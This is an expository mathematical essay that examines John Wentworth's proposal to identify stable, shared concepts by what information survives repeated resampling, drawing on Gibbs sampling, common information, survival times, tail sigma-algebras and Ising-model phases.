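# Information that survives resampling as a criterion for stable learned concepts

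## What problem is resampling meant to solve?

Resampling a variable means erasing its value and drawing a new one from its probability distribution given all the other variables. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the theory of agents, has proposed resampling as a test for concepts. Under his proposal, a concept is stable if an observer could still recover the information it carries after many rounds of resampling different parts of the world. Nearly all of the mathematics is older than the proposal. Wentworth added the goal of using it to identify the concepts that different minds looking at the same world should end up sharing.

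### Same predictions, different explanations

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets up the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probability model of the same environment. The two models give every possible observation the same probability. Each model also contains latents, variables that help to explain the observations but that nobody observes directly. These latents can still differ between the two models, even though the models agree about the observations.

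Alice and Bob are predicting the rolls of a die with unknown bias. Alice explains the rolls by six hidden numbers, the chances of the six faces, and starts out thinking every combination of chances is equally likely. Bob keeps a tally instead of using hidden numbers, and gives each face a probability of (times seen + 1) divided by (rolls so far + 6). If Alice averages over every combination she thinks possible, her predictions match Bob's exactly on every roll. The die example comes from the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, where Bob instead uses a large neural network whose internals bear no obvious relation to a bias.

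Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories with identical testable consequences can have radically different internal structures. They ask the narrower question of which of Alice's concepts Bob must also have. He surely doesn't need all of them. Alice may have a latent for who made the die, for example, and Bob can do without it if the maker has no bearing on the rolls. But after 600 rolls, Bob can use his tally to estimate the chance of a six to within a percentage point or two, so in some sense he has Alice's concept of the die's bias, even though he never wrote it down.

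The same worry applies to trained networks. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. Within that family, and under a mild condition, two models with exactly equal predictions have internal representations that match up to an invertible linear map. But independently trained models almost never agree exactly, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near agreement is not enough. They constructed pairs of models whose average difference in prediction shrinks towards zero while their representations stay fixed and no linear map connects them. The proof does not show how common such pairs are. In experiments, the same researchers found substantial differences between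 the representations of some equally good image classifiers, while wider networks had more similar representations in their synthetic tests.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth bets that the worst case is rare. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he splits it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of other minds will learn and use approximately the same concepts. He thinks experiments should test the first two claims and hopes for theorems about the third.

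In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth observes that a baby needs only one or two examples to learn the word "apple". A picture of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 different forms, and a rule for recognising apples has to classify every one of them, so finding the right rule by elimination would take roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies must therefore start with a short list of things a word might mean. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence that the list comes from the structure of the world, because babies also have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and that would shorten the list just as well.

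Readers raised the opposite point in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*: people have nearly identical brains and still divide the world into different concepts. One commenter cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island, sometimes one that does not exist, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge. Wentworth argues there that minds need not all use every natural abstraction, since people on an equatorial island may have no use for the concept of snow. But he holds that the available abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so two people who both have the concept of snow cannot have notions of it that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. The navigators are a harder case than snow, since the anthropologists had seen the sea and the stars too.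 Whether they count against the hypothesis depends on what makes an abstraction natural, and the hypothesis needs a definition of that which does not simply appeal to human habits.

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, the essay that introduced resampling, Wentworth tries to base that definition on redundancy. Someone could learn from any of many objects that pencils usually consist of graphite in a wooden case, and could apply that knowledge to just as many. The rotation speed of a gear is also redundant. Any patch of its surface a few nanometres across contains a hundred or so atoms, and their average motion around the gear's centre gives a reasonably precise estimate of the whole gear's speed. The random jiggling of one atom can't be estimated from distant patches in this way.

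This suggests an answer to Alice's question. If a fact is present in many places, it survives the loss of any one of them, and Bob will find it almost wherever he looks. He can miss a fact that is present in only one place without making his predictions about the other places any worse.

### Erasing and redrawing

The resampling procedure turns "survives the loss of any one" into something that a mathematician can calculate.

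1. Take a set of variables, a joint probability distribution over them, and a starting value for each, drawn from that distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and erase its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from its probability given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then ask what the current values still reveal about the starting values.

Wentworth's first example is a collection of human genomes. If we erase one person's genome and redraw it given the rest, the new genome matches the others wherever they all agree. At a position where a tenth of the others carry a mutation, the new genome carries it with a probability of about 10%, whether or not the old one did. Resampling therefore keeps what everybody had in common but loses what was peculiar to that person.

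Statisticians will recognise the procedure as Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, because any remaining dependence makes them poor samples. Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that remains after many rounds of resampling.

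Resampling takes place inside a probability model, not on the actual gear, and uses only the joint distribution of the variables. Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observations, so if they also divide the world into the same variables, they will find that the same information in the observations survives, whatever latents each uses. The theory of natural latents was developed to answer whether each agent's own latents must contain that information.

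### A coin and its written record

The smallest worked example in the essay has two variables, a fair coin and a note that gives the result. Suppose first that the note is always right. If the note reads "heads" and we erase the coin and redraw it given the note, the coin comes back heads. If we then erase the note and redraw it given the coin, the note reads "heads" again. Each variable holds the result while the other is missing, so the original result survives however many times we repeat this.

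If the note is wrong 10% of the time, the coin and the note agree with probability 0.9, so their correlation is 0.8 (the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ). Every redraw is another copy with the same error rate, and correlations multiply along a chain of copies. The first redrawn coin has a correlation of 0.8 with the original note, the next note 0.64 and the next coin 0.512, so the correlation halves in about three redraws. After ten redraws it is about 0.11, and after a hundred it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

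The essay gives a rougher figure, a 20% chance of losing the original value at each timestep, but it also concludes that imperfect copying loses all information about the original value in the long run. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) restates a classical result that covers the coin and other samplers with two variables. The rate of loss depends on the variables' *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any function of one can have with any function of the other. For the coin and the faulty note, the maximal correlation is 0.8. A full round redraws both variables once and leaves at most 0.8 squared, or 0.64, of any correlation with the start.

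### Some vocabulary

Correlation is enough for two coins, but the general theory needs a few more ideas.

A *sigma-algebra* is the collection of yes-or-no questions that can be answered from a given body of information. Someone who knows only the number of heads in two flips can always answer "did both land heads?" but not always "did the first land heads?". Anyone who can answer some questions can also answer combinations of them formed with "not", "and" and "or", so the collection must include these combinations, even those of infinite lists of questions. Sigma-algebras are useful for comparing concepts because they don't depend on labels. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can be used to answer the same questions about temperature, so they have the same sigma-algebra.

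An event can be logically possible and still have *probability zero*. The usual example is a fair coin that lands heads on every flip forever. Nearly all theorems about long runs hold "except on an event of probability zero", and two variables that differ only on such an event count as the same variable.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. Two rolls of Alice's die are conditionally independent given the die's exact bias. If the bias is unknown, the rolls are not independent, because a six on the first makes it more likely that the die favours sixes, and so that the second will also be a six.

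*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. The entropy of one variable given another is the average uncertainty left about the first after seeing the second. It is zero when the second determines the first, as in Wentworth and Lorell's example of a picture of a bike, where any small patch reveals the bike's colour.

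*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty (entropy) of the other. A perfect note shares 1 bit with the coin. The note with 10% errors shares 0.53 bits with it, and after three redraws the newest value shares about 0.2 bits with the original note.

### What lasts and what merely recurs

If we run the faulty-note process a thousand times, for a few hundred steps each time, the coin ends on heads in about half of the runs, and the final note matches the coin in about nine out of ten. These regularities hold at every stage, however long the process continues, but they contain no information about how any particular run began. They describe the distribution the process settles into from any start, and they would look the same if every run had started from tails, so they are not information that survived.

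Detecting conserved information requires comparing the end of each run with its own start. If each run begins with a fresh flip, the coin finishes as heads about half the time whether the note is perfect or faulty. But with a perfect note the final coin always matches the first, while with a faulty one it matches no more often than chance. Conserved information is the mutual information between the starting state and a state arbitrarily late in the run.

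The pencil example can be misread in the same way. If a model is already certain that pencils contain graphite, every resampled pencil will contain graphite, but resampling has preserved no information because there was no uncertainty to resolve. The example works for someone who does not yet know what pencils contain. That person can learn the answer from the pencils on the table, and the resampled pencils preserve that information.

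A gas in a box shows both typical output and surviving information, although collisions do the erasing instead of resampling. Wentworth's research update *The Plan* (2025) describes how each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, until no observer, however intelligent, can use the initial arrangement to predict anything beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The velocities in each direction then follow a bell curve. The bell shape is typical output, common to every such gas, but the curve's width depends on the energy per molecule, so it still carries information about how this particular gas began.

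*Abstractions as Redundant Information* acknowledges that, strictly speaking, resampling conserves nothing in many models. If every combination of values has positive probability, a finite system converges to the same distribution from any starting state. A note that perfectly records a coin flip is an exception only because a coin showing heads beside a note reading "tails" has probability zero. Wentworth replies that the convergence time grows with the number of variables, often exponentially, so a large model keeps a lot of information about its starting state for longer than anyone could run the process.

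## What survives resampling in a finite system, and for how long?

In his reply, Wentworth concedes that resampling eventually erases all information in many finite models, but he relies on the erasure being slow. To judge how much of the proposal holds up, we need to know what information lasts forever and how quickly the rest fades. Probability theorists answered the first question long before Wentworth asked it, and in simple systems we can answer the second with a page of algebra.

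### Redrawing as projection

Let f be any numerical feature of a whole system, such as the number of heads among five coins. If we erase one variable and redraw it, the new value of f is random, but its expected value depends only on the other variables. This expected value is the best prediction of f from those variables, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error.

Geometry makes it easier to see what happens when we repeat this. We can represent each feature as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the correlation between their features. The features that ignore variable i form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, because sums and multiples of them also ignore variable i. The best prediction of f is the point in that subspace closest to f, called the orthogonal projection of f. *Solidarity of Gibbs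 Samplers* (2023) traces the use of projections in the study of Gibbs sampling to a 1991 paper by Amit on normally distributed variables.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the variance of f equals the variance of its best prediction from the other variables plus the average squared error of that prediction. Redrawing a variable therefore loses some of f's variance unless the other variables determine f exactly. Every variable is eventually redrawn, so f survives forever if and only if the remaining variables determine it no matter which single variable is missing.

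A feature that fails this test may still contain a part that passes. If an arrow is projected alternately onto two planes that cross along a line, it approaches the original arrow's projection onto that line. If the planes are replaced with two lines that cross at a point, the arrow shrinks to nothing. John von Neumann proved that alternating projections onto any two subspaces converge to the projection onto their intersection, and Israel Halperin extended the result to any finite number of subspaces taken in a repeating cycle. Choosing at random which variable to resample gives the same limit, because each step then applies the average of the projections, which leaves f unchanged only if every projection does. *Stochastic alternating projections* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2010) uses a related theorem of Donald Burkholder's, on repeated conditional expectations, to prove that the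 Gibbs sampler converges.

In the language of sigma-algebras, the conserved information consists of the yes-or-no questions that someone could answer no matter which single variable was hidden. Resampling the variables in a different order, or resampling some more often than others, can change how fast the remaining information disappears, but not which information is conserved.

### Connected states

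When the variables are discrete, we can find the conserved information by drawing a graph. We draw a dot for every combination of values that has positive probability, and join two dots with a line if they differ in only one variable. When we resample a variable, the system either stays at the same dot or moves along a line, so it never leaves the group of connected dots where it started. The identity of that group is therefore conserved.

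A feature that survives forever can depend only on which group a dot is in. Two joined dots differ in only one variable, and the feature must be computable without that variable, so it has the same value at both dots. Since lines connect all the dots in a group, the feature has the same value throughout the group.

For the coin with a perfect note, the drawing has two dots, one for heads with a note reading "heads" and one for tails with a note reading "tails". They differ in two variables, so no line joins them, and one bit survives. If the note is sometimes wrong, the other two combinations are also possible, and the four dots form a square. All four are then connected, so nothing survives, even if the note is wrong only once in a billion flips. More generally, nothing survives in any finite discrete system where every combination of values is possible, because we can get from any combination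 to any other by changing one variable at a time.

For two variables, Péter Gács and János Körner arrived at the same object in 1973 by asking for the largest variable that two people could each compute exactly, one seeing only X and the other only Y. This is the *common part* of X and Y. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates it with two camera systems from different manufacturers watching the same road junction. System A has one label, "car", where System B distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". The finest labels on which both systems can always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". If B's label is "SUV" and we resample it, erasing it and redrawing it given A's "car", we may get "sedan", so that distinction can disappear in one step. But the new label will always be some light vehicle, and when we redraw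 A's label given B's new one, it will be "car" again.

Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, prove the connection using a chain that draws Y given X, then a new X given that Y, and so on. This is two-variable resampling, and the common part is the label of the connected group that the chain cannot leave.

The information in the common part cannot exceed the mutual information between X and Y. The two are equal only if X and Y are independent once we know the common part. Let A, B and C be three fair coin flips, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If X records A and B while Y records A and C, the common part is A, and its one bit is all of the mutual information. Suppose instead that X is the product of A and B, and Y is the product of A and C. Both products are 0 whenever A is 0, which gives X and Y a correlation of 1/3. But all four combinations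 of X and Y are possible, so they have no common part.

Gács and Körner proved that allowing two observers an occasional mistake doesn't let them share much more than the definition permits. Suppose one person has a long list of coin flips, another has the matching list of faulty notes, and each writes down a string of bits without talking to the other. If the chance that their strings differ has to be negligible, the strings can contain only a negligible number of bits per flip, although each note shares 0.53 bits with its flip. Adding randomness doesn't help either. Yu and Tan also report a result of Ahlswede and Körner's about noisy labels for which, once we know either X or Y, the other gives no further information about the label. No such label contains more information about X and Y than the common part does.

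So two observers can have strongly correlated evidence and still have no concept that both can compute exactly. This seriously restricts a theory of shared concepts, because almost all real evidence is noisy.

### Continuous quantities

The drawing fails for continuous measurements because each exact combination of values has probability zero. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2009), in *Trivial intersection of σ-fields and Gibbs sampling*, found the condition that replaces it. Something survives the resampling of X and Y exactly when a yes-or-no question about X and another about Y have the same answer with probability 1, and that answer is not certain in advance. They also proved that long-run averages from the two-variable Gibbs sampler converge to the right values exactly when no such pair of questions exists.

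Their examples show how fragile exact survival is. Suppose a point with coordinates X and Y is drawn at random from the lower-left and upper-right quarters of a square, which touch at a corner. Either coordinate alone reveals which quarter the point is in, so one bit survives. If the upper quarter is extended slightly to the left, it hangs over part of the lower one. A point in the overhang has an X found in the lower quarter and a Y found in the upper one, so resampling can move the point from one quarter to the other through the overhang, and nothing survives, however thin the overhang is. The same is true of a point drawn from any open, connected region.

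The rule that nothing survives if every combination is possible also has to be stated more carefully here. Berti and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into two sets so finely interleaved that every stretch, however short, contains a positive length of both. They allow a point in the unit square only if both its coordinates come from the same set. Every small rectangle in the square has positive probability, so a plot of the data would show no gaps, but the information about which set the coordinates belong to survives forever. Examples like this are unlikely to matter for gears and pencils. A safe version of the rule is that nothing survives if the joint probability density is positive everywhere.

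Another of their theorems applies more directly to Wentworth's examples. If X and Y have any joint probability density, the information that survives can distinguish at most countably many alternatives, so a smoothly varying quantity can't survive exactly. A gear's rotation speed is such a quantity, and two patches of jiggling atoms determine it only approximately. If we model the jiggling with normal distributions, the density is positive everywhere and not even a rough version of the speed survives forever. Berti and colleagues note that their results extend to more than two variables, with X and Y replaced by the collections that each leave out one variable.

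### Three bits with an even sum

With two variables, "computable when any one is missing" and "computable from each one alone" mean the same thing. With three they come apart.

Suppose three bits can take only the combinations whose sum is even: 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely. Any two of the bits are independent, since all four combinations of their values are equally likely. A common part that each bit determines by itself, which is how Karakasis and Saad define it for several variables, would therefore be zero. But if we erase one bit, the other two determine its value, because the sum has to be even, so each redraw restores the value we erased. In the drawing, any two of the four dots differ in two places, so no lines connect them, and the entire state, two bits of information, survives forever.

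The same thing happens on a much larger scale with payment card numbers. The last digit is a check digit, chosen so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid. Any digit can therefore be worked out from the others. If all valid numbers are equally likely and we resample one digit at a time, the number never changes. About 50 bits survive in a 16-digit number, but nobody would call any of them a concept.

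This is a problem for the motivation behind resampling. Information present in many places survives the loss of any one, but the converse is false. Information can also survive the loss of any one variable when it is spread across all of them so that we need nearly all of them to read it. In the gear, by contrast, a single patch gives a good estimate of the speed.

If we redraw two of the three bits at a time, their starting values no longer survive indefinitely. Suppose we start from 000 and keep only the third bit. The other two must sum to an even number, so they come back as 00 or 11 with equal probability, and the first bit is now independent of its starting value. If we next keep the first bit and redraw the other two, the whole state becomes independent of the start. If we instead choose the pair at random at each step, each bit has a one-in-three chance of being kept, so its correlation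 with its starting value falls by a factor of three per step.

By the same argument as before, if we redraw k variables at a time, information survives exactly when the remaining variables determine it, no matter which k we redraw. Larger values of k give a stricter test, closer to the idea of information that is available in many places. The gear's speed would still last a long time if we erased half of its patches at every step. But the idea of resampling doesn't determine k, and redrawing all the variables at once preserves nothing. Wentworth chose to redraw one at a time, the most permissive setting.

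### How fast the rest fades

For any two variables, as for the coin and its faulty note, the rate of loss depends on the maximal correlation between functions of X and functions of Y. Geometrically, this correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspace of features of X and the subspace of features of Y. If the subspaces share a direction, the angle is zero and the maximal correlation is 1.

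Hans Witsenhausen proved that, under mild conditions, the converse also holds, so two variables have a common part if and only if their maximal correlation is 1. Karakasis and Saad explain that the result holds if either variable has finitely many values, or if the joint distribution has a suitably well-behaved density relative to the distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. Without some such condition, the correlations between functions of X and Y might approach 1 without any pair reaching it. Nothing would then survive forever, but after any number of rounds, some feature would still have kept nearly all of its correlation with the start.

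The exact and approximate answers can differ widely, as they do for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. The maximal correlation of these measurements equals their ordinary correlation. If that is 0.99, they share about 2.8 bits of mutual information but have no common part. A feature's *survival time* is the time its correlation with its own starting value takes to fall to 1/e, or roughly 0.37. Each full round of resampling multiplies the correlation with the start by 0.99 squared, or about 0.98, so the survival time here is about 50 rounds.

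Maximal correlation describes only the most durable feature. Singular value decomposition finds the others by splitting the relationship between X and Y into matched pairs of functions, one of X and one of Y. In each pair, the best prediction of the function of X, given Y, is the function of Y multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, called the singular value. The same number applies when predicting in the other direction. The largest singular value, leaving aside constant functions, is the maximal correlation. Each full round multiplies a function's correlation with its start by the square of its singular value. For the bell-curve pair, the singular values are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on. The first belongs to the measurement itself, which lasts 50 rounds. The second belongs to the measurement's distance from its mean, which lasts 25, and the tenth to a much finer detail that lasts 5.

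Most features are mixtures of these functions, and the parts of a mixture fade at different speeds. The same holds for any number of variables if we choose which one to redraw at random. The process is then reversible, meaning it has the same statistics when run backwards, and a reversible process splits into independent parts that each fade at their own rate. The spectral gap is the fraction that the slowest part loses per step. According to *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers* (2026), if the one-at-a-time sampler has a positive gap, so do the versions that redraw variables in blocks.

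The faulty note shows why survival times are more useful than the exact answer. If the note has an error rate of e, each redraw multiplies the correlation by 1 − 2e. Information about the original flip lasts between four and five redraws at a 10% error rate, about 50 at 1%, and about 500,000 at one in a million. It is permanent only if the error rate is exactly zero, so the exact answer drops from one bit to none as soon as errors become possible. Yet nobody running the process for a few thousand steps could tell a one-in-a-million error rate from zero.

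### A thousand flips of a bent coin

A larger system lets us compare a shared fact with a private one. Take n flips of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely beforehand to be any value from 0 to 1. The bias is not one of the variables. At each step we choose a flip at random, erase it and redraw it given the others. Each flip could also represent one of n people, with heads meaning that the person carries a mutation at a particular position in the genome.

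Suppose that k of the flips are heads. Erasing a random flip removes k/n heads on average, which leaves k(1 − 1/n) among the other n − 1. Bob's tally rule for the die works for a coin too, with two faces instead of six, so the new flip is heads with probability (heads among the others + 1)/(n + 1). The expected number of heads after the step is therefore

k(1 − 1/n) + [k(1 − 1/n) + 1]/(n + 1).

If we measure the head count by its distance from the overall average, n/2, this simplifies to

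expected new distance = (1 − 2/(n(n + 1))) × old distance.

For 1,000 flips, each step reduces the correlation by one part in 500,500, so the head count survives for about 500,500 steps. The survival time grows with the square of the number of flips, n, because each step changes the count by at most one, and a random walk needs about n² steps to move a distance of n.

The shared fact lasts about 500 times as long as the facts peculiar to one flip. If heads score 1 and tails score 0, a similar calculation shows that each step multiplies the difference between two particular flips, on average, by 1 − (n + 2)/(n(n + 1)). With 1,000 flips, the difference has a survival time of 999 steps, about as long as the process takes to choose a given flip once. The difference between a single flip and the average of all the flips fades at the same rate.

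A flip's own correlation with its starting value lasts beyond 1,000 steps, because a flip that began as heads is a sign that the coin is biased towards heads, and the redrawn flip reflects that bias too. About a third of a flip's variance comes from the coin's bias and two thirds from chance. The chance part fades in about 1,000 steps, but the other third lasts as long as the head count does. The flip's overall correlation therefore falls quickly at first and then almost levels off near 1/3. It passes the conventional cut-off of 1/e, which is only slightly higher than 1/3, after about 2,900 steps. With a cut-off of 0.3, the same flip would have a survival time of about 54,000 steps. A single survival time can badly misrepresent mixed features like this one, so it is better to separate the parts first.

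Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008) analysed a version that includes the bias as a variable in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*. Each round draws a new bias given the number of heads, then redraws all n flips given that bias. They found that each round multiplies the correlation between the current and initial head counts by 1 − 2/(n + 2). For 1,000 flips, this gives a survival time of 500.5 rounds, which is again about 500,500 redrawn flips.

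They also measured how long starting with all heads continues to affect the process, using the largest difference that the starting point makes to the probability of any event. With 100 flips, that difference is still more than 0.18 after 50 rounds, but less than 0.02 after 200. The same would happen with Wentworth's genomes. If all 1,000 people carry a mutation, the next redrawn genome lacks it with probability 1/1,001, and once one genome lacks it, another is more likely to. Information that everyone shared at the start therefore lasts for hundreds of rounds, but not indefinitely.

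### Measuring a stick

Wentworth illustrates slow loss with a stick of unknown length that someone has measured N times, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. He redraws the length given the measurements, then all the measurements given the length, and repeats. The new length differs from the average of the old measurements by about σ/√N, and the average of the new measurements differs from the new length by about the same amount. Each round therefore shifts the length by about σ√(2/N). Since the shifts are random, they partly cancel, and the total drift after T rounds is about σ√(2T/N).

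He concludes that the length survives if N is much larger than T and disappears if T is much larger than N. This is right, but the dividing line also depends on how precisely we want to know the length. Suppose there are 100 measurements with a typical error of 1 centimetre. After 50 rounds the length has drifted by about 1 centimetre, so we can no longer recover it to the nearest centimetre. Information about whether the stick was long or short compared with other sticks lasts much longer.

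To work out how much longer, we need an assumption about how stick lengths vary. Wentworth assumed that every length was equally likely, in which case the drift never stops and correlations are undefined. If lengths instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, we can use Diaconis and colleagues' formula for normal distributions, dividing the error variance σ² by N because we average N measurements. Each round multiplies the correlation by Nτ²/(Nτ² + σ²), so the survival time is about Nτ²/σ² rounds. With 100 measurements and a τ of 10 centimetres, that is about 10,000 rounds, by which time the length typically differs from its starting value by about 11 centimetres. With one measurement, it is about 100 rounds.

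In both examples, doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the number of rounds that the shared quantity survives. That is much slower than the exponential growth that Wentworth appeals to in his general defence of the idea. Nothing blocks small changes in the coin's bias or the stick's length. The bias can drift from 70% heads to 69%, and then to 68%, without passing through anything improbable.

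### Barriers and thresholds

Survival time does grow exponentially when the shared fact has a few well-separated alternatives. Suppose that 101 people each noted the result of the earlier fair coin flip, that each note has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and that the coin is lost. We resample the notes one at a time. If the coin landed heads, about 91 of the notes will read "heads". For the majority to change, the notes would have to pass through a near-tie, and the probability of finding exactly 50 of the 101 reading "heads" is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. The majority verdict's survival time is therefore more than 10²³ redraws, and each extra note multiplies it by roughly 1.7.

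Neither the majority verdict nor a single faulty note is permanent, since every combination of notes is possible. Under the exact theory, both belong in the same class as the flips and the stick, and nothing survives. But in a noisy finite system, information can last anywhere from about four redraws to more than anyone could ever carry out. Wentworth's defence is therefore sound for some concepts, but he has given up a definition that sorts information into conserved and lost, and has to say how long information must survive to qualify.

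For the 101 notes, information about which people made mistakes is lost after about a hundred redraws, while the majority verdict lasts for more than 10²³. Any threshold between those two numbers picks out the same single bit, the majority verdict.

The 1,000 flips have no such gap. The head count contains a series of features, each finer than the last, and the algebra that gave the first survival time gives n(n + 1)/(j(j + 1)) steps for the j-th. The first feature, whether the coin favours heads or tails and how strongly, lasts 500,500 steps. The second lasts about 167,000, the third about 83,000, and the thirty-first about 1,009, which is hardly longer than the differences between individual flips last. A threshold of 300,000 steps would keep only the first feature, while one of 2,000 would keep about twenty more, and the probability model gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

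## What survives when the system is infinitely large?

The survival times of the bent coin's head count and the notes' majority verdict both grow without limit as variables are added. With infinitely many variables, both facts should therefore last forever, and we should not need a threshold to distinguish them from details that fade. Wentworth takes this approach in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, whose theorems are about infinitely large models. He offered them at a physicist's level of rigour and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors. Much of the rigorous theory already existed in pure probability and the physics of magnets.

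### The tail

The *tail sigma-algebra*, or tail, of an infinite list of variables is the collection of yes-or-no questions that someone could still answer no matter which finite set of the variables they ignored. For an infinite run of coin flips, "does the proportion of heads converge to one half?" is a tail question, because no finite number of flips can affect the answer. "Was there at least one head?" is not a tail question, because the only head might be among the ignored flips.

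If the variables are independent, the answer to every tail question is certain in advance. This is Andrei Kolmogorov's zero-one law, and the proof is short. We can answer a tail question without the first n variables, so its answer is independent of them. That is true for every n, so the answer is independent of the whole list. The whole list also determines the answer, so the answer is independent of itself. The probability p of a "yes" then satisfies p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1.

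A tail is called *trivial* if every event in it has probability 0 or 1. The flips of a bent coin with an unknown bias are not independent, and their tail is not trivial, because the long-run proportion of heads equals the bias. So with infinitely many variables, a smoothly varying quantity such as the bias can survive resampling exactly, although Berti and colleagues showed that none can with two variables that have a joint density.

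### Why resampling conserves the tail

The projection argument for finite systems also works for infinite ones. We give each variable a fixed, positive chance of being chosen, with the chances adding up to 1, because we can't choose uniformly from an infinite list. As before, the answer to a question survives forever if and only if the remaining variables determine it no matter which single variable is missing.

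Every tail question passes this test, since a single variable is a finite set. The converse needs the condition that no finite block of variables is subject to a hard constraint. That is, every combination of values inside a finite block has positive probability, whatever the values outside it.

Suppose that this holds, that each variable has finitely many possible values, and that the answer to some question survives one-at-a-time resampling. If we fix the values outside any finite block, we can turn any combination of values inside it into any other by changing one variable at a time. No single change affects the answer, because the other variables determine it. All combinations inside the block therefore give the same answer, so the values outside the block determine it. Since this is true of every finite block, the question belongs to the tail.

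The condition is needed for the intermediate combinations. The other variables determine the answer only up to an event of probability zero, which leaves the answer unconstrained for combinations that never occur. For an example of what goes wrong without the condition, suppose there are infinitely many independent coins, each with its own perfect note, so that a coin and its note never mismatch. One-at-a-time resampling then conserves every flip, which is infinitely many bits, but the tail is trivial by Kolmogorov's zero-one law.

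Without hard constraints, the same information survives however many variables we redraw at once, as long as the number is finite. With hard constraints, the number can matter, but if we allow redraws of every finite size, only the tail survives. Wentworth has suggested resampling small sets of variables together for a similar reason, to get rid of pairs that are tightly coupled to each other and to nothing else.

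### Pure phases

Physicists who model a magnet usually derive the probability of each arrangement from its energy. *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures* (Friedli and Velenik, 2017) explains that this fails for an infinite magnet because the total energy is undefined and each arrangement has probability zero. Roland Dobrushin, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle instead specified the probabilities for each finite block given everything outside it. A *Gibbs measure* is any probability distribution for the infinite system that matches all of these conditional probabilities.

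In a finite system where every combination is possible, the rules that a resampler uses to redraw a block completely determine the joint distribution. In an infinite system, the same rules may allow more than one joint distribution, and the information about which one the system has survives resampling.

If two distributions obey the rules, so does any mixture of them, such as the one we get by flipping a coin to choose which to draw from. A *pure phase* is a Gibbs measure that is not a mixture of others. A Gibbs measure is pure exactly when its tail is trivial. To see one direction, suppose the answer to some tail question is "yes" with probability 30%. Learning the answer can't change how we redraw a finite block, because the variables outside the block already determine the answer. The distribution given "yes" and the distribution given "no" therefore both obey the rules, and the original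 is a 30:70 mixture of them. For the other direction, Friedli and Velenik prove that for any two different pure phases there is a tail question whose answer is certainly "yes" in one and certainly "no" in the other. In a mixture of the two, the answer is uncertain, so the tail is not trivial.

Every Gibbs measure is a mixture of pure phases in exactly one way, and the tail determines which phase an arrangement came from. Eugene Dynkin proved a very general version of this theorem in 1978, and Hans-Otto Georgii's textbook *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions* gives the standard account. So in a system without hard constraints, the information that resampling conserves is the identity of the pure phase.

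Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock proved the matching result for the dynamics in the 1970s. They studied magnets in which each site waits a random time and then takes a new direction that depends on its neighbours. If the process starts from a Gibbs measure, every feature's correlation with its starting value fades to zero if and only if that measure is pure.

### One bit in a magnet

The Ising model is the standard simple model of a magnet. Each site of an infinite square grid points up or down and tends to point the same way as its four neighbours. When we redraw a site, the odds of up against down are e^(2βs) to 1, where s is the number of up neighbours minus the number of down neighbours. β measures how strongly neighbours influence each other and falls as the temperature rises. No finite block is subject to a hard constraint, however large β is, so the surviving information is the tail.

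What the tail contains depends on whether β is above or below a critical value of about 0.44. At that value, a site with four up neighbours is resampled as up with odds of about 34 to 1, and a site with three up and one down with odds of about 5.8 to 1. When β is lower, neighbours have less influence and the temperature is above critical. Only one Gibbs measure then obeys the rules, so it is pure and nothing survives. When β is higher, the temperature is below critical and there are exactly two pure phases, one mostly up and one mostly down. Friedli and Velenik note that this is one of the very few interesting models for which anyone knows the complete list. The only information in the tail is then whether the magnetisation, which is the average direction over larger and larger boxes, is up or down.

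Suppose that a site with four up neighbours has odds of 100 to 1 of being up. About 98% of the sites then point in the majority direction, according to a formula that Lars Onsager announced and C. N. Yang later proved. If the magnet is equally likely to be in either phase, any single site is good evidence about any other, however far away, and the two agree about 97% of the time. Once we know the majority direction, distant sites still agree 97% of the time, but we no longer learn anything about one by looking at the other.

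One bit survives if the two phases are equally likely, about 0.47 bits if the up phase has a 90% probability, and none if we already know the phase.

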